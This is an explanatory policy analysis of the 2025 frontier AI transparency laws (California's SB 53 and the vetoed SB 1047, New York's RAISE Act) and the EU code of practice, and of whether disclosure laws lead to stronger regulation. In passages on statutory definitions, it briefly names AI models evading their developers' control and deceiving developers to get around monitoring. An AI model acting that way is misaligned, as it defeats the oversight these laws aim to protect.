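# The frontier AI transparency laws of 2025 as a test of gradual regulation

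## The three instruments and the vetoed bill before them

In 2025 California and New York enacted laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, published a code of practice for them. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. All three deal with very large-scale harm, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, and all three rely heavily on disclosure. A developer writes down how it assesses and reduces such risks, makes some of that public, and reports serious incidents to the authorities. Neither American law requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model.

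California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. Much of the argument about the 2025 laws depends on how one interprets the year between the veto and the signing.

### Which developers the laws cover

The legislators who wrote SB 53 worried about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They expected these dangers to come from the most advanced models, which few companies can build. In the bill's findings, they said they wanted to track that frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also conceded that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later and the state might then need another law.

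The drafters used two numerical tests to separate the few from the many. The compute test applies to the model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks.) Operations that the developer uses for later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) count toward the total. For scale, SB 1047 defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs fall short of theoretical capacity and take longer.

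The revenue test applies to the company. A large frontier developer is a developer of a frontier model that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on this group. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report the most serious incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework, and it cannot be fined under SB 53, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that only uses another company's model has no duties, because it has not trained a model above 10^26 operations.

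Google is a clear example of a covered company. Its revenue is many times the $500 million threshold, and it builds frontier models, although developers seldom publish their training totals, so outsiders mostly infer that a given model exceeds the compute threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how a company can fall outside the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, alongside Google's Gemini 2.0, and cited the company as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model that a test of company size would miss. A developer in that position, with revenue under $500 million, is exempt from the framework duty however capable its model is. If it also trains efficiently enough to stay under 10^26 operations, the law does not apply to it at all.

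Training compute has several advantages as a regulatory threshold, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A developer can estimate it before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But compute predicts risk poorly. It doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, it becomes outdated quickly as training methods improve, and it omits the growing share of computing that a model uses while answering rather than learning. They advised legislators to treat compute, if they used it at all, as an easy first filter, and cautioned against customary measures of company size. California's legislature then combined a compute test with a company-size test. This excludes large firms that only dabble in AI, which addresses one of their concerns, but it does nothing about small, efficient developers. As a partial remedy, the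 state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, though changing them remains up to the legislature.

In the European Union, the default threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the regulator may also consider other criteria, such as how many business users a model has.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer could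 not have used or released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or a model's own criminal conduct, or comparably grave harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued for damages. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill would also have created a nine-member state Board of Frontier Models.

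Legislators "overwhelmingly passed" the bill, as Michigan Public (2024) put it. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate first passed it on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as reported in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

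Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities were and where they were heading.

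Governor Newsom still supported regulation in principle when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. SB 53, which he signed twelve months later, singles out large models by training compute, just as SB 1047 did, and does not distinguish between a model's high-risk and everyday uses. Two of the three complaints in the veto message therefore apply to SB 53 about as well as they applied to SB 1047. Only the complaint about evidence prompted a direct response.

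### The working group and SB 53

That response began on the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named three people to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047 in print, as Fortune (2024) noted.

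The three led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It issued a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final California Report on 17 June. The report summarizes its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what developers know about their own systems but create independent ways to check their claims. It took no position on any bill.

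Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and he greatly expanded it that summer. In his 9 July announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the bill would add disclosure and incident-reporting duties drawn from the report and keep its existing whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

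SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce such risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in these reports, and must regularly send the state's Office of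 Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
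- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer.

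The legislature cited the report in the bill's findings. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap" and presented SB 53 as building on it. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) as a move toward their principles. All of them had reasons to present the law as the result of expert advice, so these statements are weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind. Wiener's amendments are better evidence that the report shaped the text, because they came three weeks after it and followed its recommendations.

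### The RAISE Act and the European code

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's SB 53, but only after it was rewritten. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 once lawmakers had agreed to chapter amendments, New York's term for a follow-up bill that changes a signed law in ways the governor and legislature have negotiated. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the version she first signed required yearly independent audits and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has neither requirement. Its definitions closely follow SB 53, as do its duties to produce a framework and transparency reports. It is tougher than the California law in some respects. Developers get 72 hours rather than 15 days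 to report a critical safety incident, repeat violations can bring a $3 million penalty, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to write further rules. References to "the RAISE Act" can mean either version, but the amended one is the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European text is a code of practice rather than a law. It supports the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones because of what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm. Independent experts drafted the code to show providers how they could meet those duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool in three chapters, of which only the one on safety and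 security is specific to the most advanced models. A provider that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. One that does not sign must satisfy the Act some other way. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

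The table sets these events in order, along with a vote in Washington that kept the field open for the states.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The California Senate passes SB 1047 for the first time |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047; the Senate gives final approval |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and names the leaders of the working group |
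| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The working group issues its draft report |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes the final California Report |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposal to stop states from regulating AI |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener expands SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the code of practice |
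| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the original RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect; California's first yearly reports under SB 53 fall due |

### What the comparison has to explain

California's legislature passed both the strict bill and the milder one. SB 1047 cleared both houses in 2024 with its audit requirement included, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and in 2025 he signed SB 53. Any account of why SB 53 succeeded therefore has to explain Newsom's decision before it explains the legislature's. New York partly fits the same pattern, since a stricter text reached the governor's desk there too and the negotiation over her signature produced a milder one. This does not prove that California's legislators would have passed SB 1047 a second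 time, because nobody asked them to in 2025.

The European code is one way of meeting binding duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The EU enacted no transparency law in 2025, so the three instruments do not show three governments independently settling on the same modest level of regulation in a single year. The EU passed a broad statute first and worked out the details afterwards, whereas California and New York began with disclosure and have no comparably broad AI statute.

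People who want stronger control of advanced AI disagree about how to interpret these events. Some favour an incremental strategy of passing modest rules first, then using the information, public offices and political alliances those rules create to pass stronger ones. Others think the laws of 2025 are the most that ordinary politics will allow, and too little for the danger, a view that can be called the ceiling reading. Both camps can point to the same two years of events. Do those events give good reason to expect disclosure laws like these to lead to stronger ones, or do they suggest that legislation will go little further?

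## What gradual regulation predicts and what would count against it

The argument for regulating in small steps is much older than AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the American political scientist Lindblom described two ways an administrator could set policy on inflation. He could list every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, decide how to trade them off against each other, and then compare all possible policies, including the abolition of prices and markets. Or he could aim for level prices, disregard most other values for the moment, and compare the few options within reach. Lindblom thought that real officials use the second method and are right to, because nobody can do the calculation the first method requires, while an official who changes policy a little at a time can see what each change does and correct it.

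According to a later assessment, *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, the evidence for Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959, but the evidence for his alternative, making policy in small steps, is more mixed. Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors, and a frontier AI catastrophe might not leave a chance to try again. Lindblom's argument also gives no reason to expect successive steps to go in the same direction, since a legislature can weaken a law in small steps too. The case for gradual regulation therefore also depends on the claim that passing a modest law makes a stronger one more likely.

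### How a weak law could grow

Political scientists call this kind of effect policy feedback. Paul Pierson, in his 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argued that policies reshape later politics. A new programme gives some groups money, information or a reason to organise, and it changes what officials and voters regard as normal. Those groups then fight over the next law. Feedback can also strengthen a law's opponents. A disclosure law could plausibly lead to stronger regulation in four ways: it produces evidence, builds expertise in government, gives complying companies a reason to want their rivals bound, and leaves a statute that legislators can amend.

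The California Report argued mainly from the need for evidence. It took the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for proof may find that it is too late to act. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence, such as published safety practices, access for outside researchers and reports of harm. To show how little outsiders knew, they cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models in use. They expected better information to help legislators judge whether they needed to require more.

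In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published that November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) restated the dilemma, warning that governments that act too soon might *entrench* ineffective policies. They presented SB 53 as a source of evidence for later policy and wrote that it should not be "the final chapter". Several of them had worked on the California Report, so their account reflects the hopes of people whose ideas helped shape the law. Their concern about entrenchment also applies to disclosure laws, which can be ineffective and hard to replace.

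A legal duty can also create expertise. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece, discussed a July 2026 law requiring the largest developers in Illinois to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The profession that would do these audits barely exists. The piece compared the law to the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which built a profession around auditing company accounts, with rules on independence, documented methods and a named partner who signs. In this account, lawmakers need not wait for experts, because the duty creates demand for them.

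The best evidence on how companies and legislators respond comes from older disclosure laws. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones, and found several cases in which companies subject to the rules later wanted them extended. Large food companies pushed for nutrition labels in sectors that the law had exempted. Restaurant associations in Los Angeles opposed hygiene grades at first, then fought attempts by some restaurants to escape parts of the system. Senator Scott Wiener appealed to the same interest in July 2025, saying that SB 53 would turn the voluntary commitments of leading developers into law and create a "level playing field". A developer that already publishes a safety framework gives up little when the law requires one, and gains if a less careful competitor has to publish one too.

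Fung and colleagues also compared a law that legislators kept amending with one that stagnated. In 1990, Washington State passed a law on telling communities about released sex offenders. Its legislature strengthened the law in 1994, 1997, 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2005, eventually requiring hotel owners to warn other guests. Residents had strong reasons to demand more information, and the offenders had little political influence. A 1959 federal law on disclosing labour unions' finances had no such support. Until 2000, union members who wanted a report, which often ran to more than a hundred pages, had to visit a government reading room or order a copy by post. The first major change came 44 years later, in 2003, with support from business interests outside the unions rather than from union members.

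Across their cases, Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve. Legislators usually create them during a scandal, and support fades once the scandal does. The burden falls on a few organisations that can lobby, while the benefits are spread over many people who mostly don't lobby. The systems that improved tended to have organised groups using the information, some disclosers who benefited from it, or both. SB 53 starts with the unfavourable pattern, since a handful of developers bear the burden and the public is supposed to benefit. Its prospects therefore depend on whether organised groups use the filings and whether some developers come to benefit from disclosure. Fung and colleagues chose their cases deliberately, so their results suggest what to look for but can't be used to estimate an AI law's odds.

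A law can also grow without doing much good. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" that must be completed for disclosure to work. People must notice and understand the information and change their choices, and companies must notice the change and respond by reducing the risk. The paper advises governments to look for other tools when experts disagree on how to measure a risk, nobody can explain it clearly, or the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. For some hazards, such as mercury in food, it suggests a ban might work better.

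Frontier AI comes uncomfortably close to meeting those conditions. Bommasani and colleagues themselves called current methods of evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc". Few customers are likely to choose a chatbot by comparing frontier AI frameworks, so the cycle depends on regulators, researchers, journalists and rival companies. Still, disclosure can change behaviour before anyone reads the results. Weil and colleagues noted that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution before the public and press reacted to the required reports. An AI developer might similarly fix a weakness rather than describe it.

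### How a weak law could stay weak

A modest law can use up the political attention that a stronger one would need. Once legislators have passed something called an AI safety law, they can tell voters they have dealt with the problem. Bommasani and colleagues described a related case from the early internet. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted him, but policymakers did not reform the insecure design that had let the program spread, and the flaws became much harder to fix as the network grew. Bommasani and colleagues saw this as a reason to act while a policy window is open, but it is equally a warning against using that window for a minor response. This objection applies only if a stronger law could have passed at the time, and in California the governor had just vetoed one.

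Companies may also shape the standards that are supposed to bind them. Tobacco is the most worrying precedent in the California Report, because it involved a disclosure law. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", as the companies had lobbied for. They fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and weaker federal rules overrode the states' attempts to go further. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to reveal much of what they knew, and led to a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that AI companies need not share the tobacco industry's motives. But SB 53 leaves each large developer to write its own framework, and outside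 checks can depend on companies too. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

A weak law can become the model that other governments copy. Companies that want a uniform standard may help such a law spread but also keep it from being strengthened. According to Fung and colleagues, some food manufacturers came to support federal nutrition labels partly to avoid a different standard in each state. An AI developer with the same preference would welcome SB 53's rules binding its rivals everywhere, and would oppose any state that required more. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*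 (2026). A federal version could extend disclosure to the whole country, but if it also preempted state law, states could no longer add requirements.

Finally, gradual regulation may be too slow. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them. Bommasani and colleagues counted seat belts as a success but conceded that society has "just a fraction of the time" to settle the rules for AI. Lindblom answered the general charge of slowness in a 1979 sequel to his essay. *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a Travelwest briefing for transport planners, paraphrases his answer: the speed of change depends on the size of each step multiplied by how often the steps come. Frequent small steps can therefore bring change faster than rare large ones. Whether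 legislatures can move that quickly on AI is an empirical question.

### Six checks on the record

Both views predict some of the same events, so a list of new laws cannot show which view is right. The table lists six checks and the results that would favor one view over the other.

| Check | Would favour the incremental strategy | Would favour the ceiling reading | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Legislators drop strict duties but keep ways to restore them, such as regular reviews or rule-making powers | Strict duties keep failing at the same point, even as evidence of danger grows | A mild law passes after a strict one fails |
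| Compliance | Developers make specific commitments and keep them when this is costly | Developers publish vague documents, or weaken them when a commitment starts to bind, and face no penalty | Developers publish what they already published voluntarily |
| Information gained | Filings contain important facts that outsiders lacked, and officials use them | Filings repeat public material, or serious events fall outside the reporting duty | Officials receive new facts but do nothing visible with them |
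| Capacity built | Public offices gain staff, money and the skill to challenge a developer's claims | Offices remain understaffed or rely on developers' own judgements | A state sets rules for auditors but requires no audits |
| Stronger follow-up | A later law adds outside checks or limits on release, using evidence, offices or allies from the first | Later laws copy the disclosure duties, or preempt stricter ones | A stronger law follows a public disaster |
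| Speed | The gap between steps shrinks, and new duties take effect before the risks they address become severe | Duties take effect long after the danger has arrived | Legislators act often, but each step is small |

The passage of the 2025 laws is the weakest test of gradual regulation, because both an incrementalist and someone who thinks only mild bills can pass would expect a mild bill to succeed where SB 1047 failed. Whether legislators later adopt the provisions they dropped is more informative. Wiener's February 2026 prediction that audit requirements could return under California's next governor offers such a test, since it can turn out wrong.

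Compliance is stronger evidence for gradual regulation when a developer has to give something up to comply. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Delaying a profitable release because the company's framework requires it would be much stronger evidence than publishing the framework on time, which demands little of the company.

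Judging how much new information the filings provide requires comparing them with what was already public. The most promising filings are the summaries of risks from internal use, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about models that companies use only in-house. Large developers must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

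California produced an ambiguous result on capacity in September 2026. Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set standards for AI auditors and require them to register, but neither law requires a developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An incrementalist can call this the groundwork for mandatory audits, while a sceptic can point out that the state has again stopped short of requiring them. The laws will clearly support the incremental strategy only if the state later requires audits or enough developers voluntarily choose rigorous ones.

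The most direct test of gradual regulation is whether stronger laws follow the first ones. A law is stronger than SB 53 if it makes a developer submit to outside checks, restricts what the developer may build or release, or extends such duties to more companies. If another state adopts the same disclosure rules, regulation has spread but not become stronger. The first law must also help cause the second, because a frightening incident could produce a strict law in a state that had never passed a weak one. The evidence for this feedback is stronger if legislators cite filings made under the first law, if its offices help write the second, or if companies that complied with the first law lobby for the second.

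The speed of regulation should be measured by when duties take effect, because companies don't have to comply until then. California passed laws on frontier AI in both 2025 and 2026, which is fairly quick for a legislature. Yet AB 1405 as signed does not require auditors to register until 2029, although Newsom soon ordered agencies to bring some deadlines in the two auditor laws forward by about a year. Even if incrementalists are right that each law makes the next one easier to pass, gradual regulation could still fail if the harm comes before the law that would have prevented it.

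## What the American texts kept and dropped

SB 1047 would have held developers to a legal standard of care and forbidden them to release models that fell short of it. SB 53 instead requires each developer to set, publish and follow its own standard. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2025, SB 53 also contained milder forms of several SB 1047 duties, including yearly audits, but legislators removed most of these before Governor Newsom signed the bill. New York's RAISE Act shrank in a similar way between June 2025 and March 2026.

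Comparing the drafts shows which duties legislators gave up and when, but not whether those duties would have worked, because no developer ever had to obey them. Annual audits might have exposed a dangerous weakness, or they might have produced reports that nobody read.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

The state Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0 before the bill required any safety disclosures. Senator Wiener added these requirements in July 2025. That version applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue, and left the size of the fines blank.

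The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter, producing the strongest version it reached. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the amendments. Wiener agreed to yearly independent audits from 2030, a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut its models down, and fines of up to $10 million. He also accepted a $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups.

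Wiener's amendments of 5 September took much of this out again. The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, listed thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July and attributed them to opponents' concerns. The amended text, which became law, dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the top fine to $1 million.

### Duties that weakened at each stage

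SB 1047 mainly required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard that courts apply in negligence cases. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives novices useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and that its filters often fail to stop this. Under SB 1047, releasing the model could have been illegal even if the company's policy allowed it, because a court could have found the risk unreasonable. Under the July version of SB 53, the developer could have released it but would have had to publish its reasons, how it reached the decision and the limits of its testing. Under the signed version, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to follow its framework. The release breaks SB 53 only if the developer violates its own framework, fails to publish what it must, or misleads people about the risk.

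The idea of care remains in the legislative findings, which are not binding. In July the drafters wrote that collective safety would "depend in part on large developers taking due care", and New York's legislators later adopted almost the same sentence. Both groups therefore recognised that disclosure was not enough by itself, but they left it to the developers to take due care.

SB 1047's duty to build in a full shutdown was weakened in the same way. The July version of SB 53 would only have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled. The signed law requires developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but doesn't list shutdown among the framework's required topics. A developer may well describe a shutdown procedure in its framework, but the law doesn't require it to have one.

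SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. The July version of SB 53 delayed them until 2030, and the September version dropped them. In its July analysis, the committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but conceded that few qualified AI auditors existed. The delay gave the market four years to produce them. The July audit was also narrower than the one in SB 1047. An SB 1047 auditor would have checked whether a developer complied with the bill, including its standard of care. The July auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge, so a company with a lax but clearly written protocol could have passed. Removing the audit in September therefore eliminated a valuable check on companies' honesty, but legislators had already given up the check on whether companies' precautions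 were good enough.

Removing the requirement for independent assessment also departed from the California Report, which had called such assessment essential. The signed law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. Wiener's claim to have built on the report is fair for transparency and incident reporting but much weaker for verification.

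SB 1047 would have regulated operators of large computing clusters as well as AI developers. Operators would have needed procedures for finding out whether a customer intended to train a covered model, with fines of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. This could have given the state a source of information about large training runs other than the developers. Neither the July version of SB 53 nor the signed law contains a similar requirement.

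Legislators also reduced officials' power to update the law. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models could have issued regulations changing which models the law covered. The July version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power from 2027, though smaller developers and those well behind the frontier would have stayed exempt until the legislature decided otherwise. The signed law replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

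### What SB 53 added to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety records and allowed the attorney general to ask for unredacted copies. The idea of a mandatory public safety document therefore predates 2025, although SB 53 deserves credit for getting one into law.

SB 53 added a transparency report at each release. Under SB 1047, a developer would have assessed a model before release and kept the results. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of the assessment when the model comes out, and can include it in the technical document that many companies already issue, often called a system card. Outsiders can't judge whether a model is dangerous from the minimum report required of a smaller frontier developer, which covers only the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types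 of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

SB 53 gives more attention to developers' internal use of their models than SB 1047 did, but restricts it less. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from using its own model, except for training and testing, if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 doesn't prohibit such use and only requires developers to report on its risks. The July version of the bill would have made them publish those assessments on their websites. The September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries to the state, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model while the public does not.

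The signed law also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and lets the attorney general seek a fine if it doesn't. The July draft required developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the September draft added "comply with". This makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no test for whether the justification is good.

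How much the public learns depends on small differences in wording. The July draft required a protocol "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's tests. If a company hired an outside evaluator, it also had to disclose how long the evaluator had access to the model before release, whether the evaluator was independent and what the company stopped it from saying. If an evaluator had only three days with a model and a contract that forbade publishing criticism, the company would have had to disclose both facts. The signed law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which a company could plausibly satisfy by naming the firm and describing its tests.

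### Which harms and companies count

Legislators broadened the definition of catastrophic risk in one way and narrowed it in another. The July committee lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, and the signed law kept the lower number. But the earlier drafts counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the signed law counts only a single incident. If a model carried out fifty separate cyberattacks that each caused $30 million in damage, the July wording could have counted them together as one course of conduct causing $1.5 billion in damage. The signed law might treat each attack as a separate incident, far below the $1 billion threshold.

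The drafters also removed help with cyberattacks from the list of dangerous acts. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the signed law covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack in which a criminal directs the model at every step could therefore fall outside the definition, unless the model also evades someone's control. The law still covers expert-level help to a human with weapons of mass destruction.

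Replacing training cost with revenue changed which companies face the full duties. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a start-up that had raised $2 billion, spent $300 million training a model above 10^26 operations and not yet sold anything. Under SB 53, the same start-up has only the basic duties of a small developer. The September text was slightly broader than the July committee's version, which would have exempted the start-up altogether. But it was much narrower for a developer with, for example, $300 million in revenue, which would have had the full duties under the July version and only the basic ones under the September text.

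The signed law also lowered the maximum fine for the worst violations and raised it for minor ones. The scale the committee proposed in July set a maximum of $10,000 for an accidental violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, and let a first offender avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. The maximum was $100,000 for a knowing violation without serious danger, or an accidental one that created such danger. It was $1 million for a knowing violation that created serious danger, rising to $10 million if repeated. The signed law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with fines adjusted for severity, and no right to fix the problem first. The maximum is now a tenth of the July figure for the worst repeat offender and, in theory, a hundred times higher for a company that is late with a document. Business groups complained of a $1 million fine for a possible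 paperwork error.

### The same pattern in New York

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. According to the bill-tracking site Open States, the Senate printed amended versions on 3 June and 9 June, and both houses passed the second version on 12 June. The bill reached Governor Hochul almost six months later, on 9 December.

The bill New York's legislature passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary from July 2025, lists the ban on unreasonably risky releases first among the bill's duties. The ban applied to risks of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious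 injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Newsom had vetoed a similar ban nine months before the New York bill passed. The attorney general could have sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's penalties of 10 and 30 percent would come to the same amounts for a $100 million training run.

Sources disagree about whether the bill still required audits when it passed. Cooley's analysis listed them among the duties in the version that Hochul first signed. The 3 June version, which the New York State Senate has published, required a yearly independent audit of compliance and a redacted public report. But *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, describes the audit as part of the bill "as introduced" and reports that it did not make the final law. *New York Amends the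 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main changes of 2026 as a narrower class of large developers and lower fines. Legislators most likely removed the audit in the 9 June version, before either house voted. If so, New York offers weaker evidence that audits could pass than Cooley's account implies, though its legislature did pass the ban on unreasonably risky releases. California's committee may have made the same mistake as Cooley, since its July analysis cited New York's audit requirement in arguing for one in SB 53 and linked to the 3 June version.

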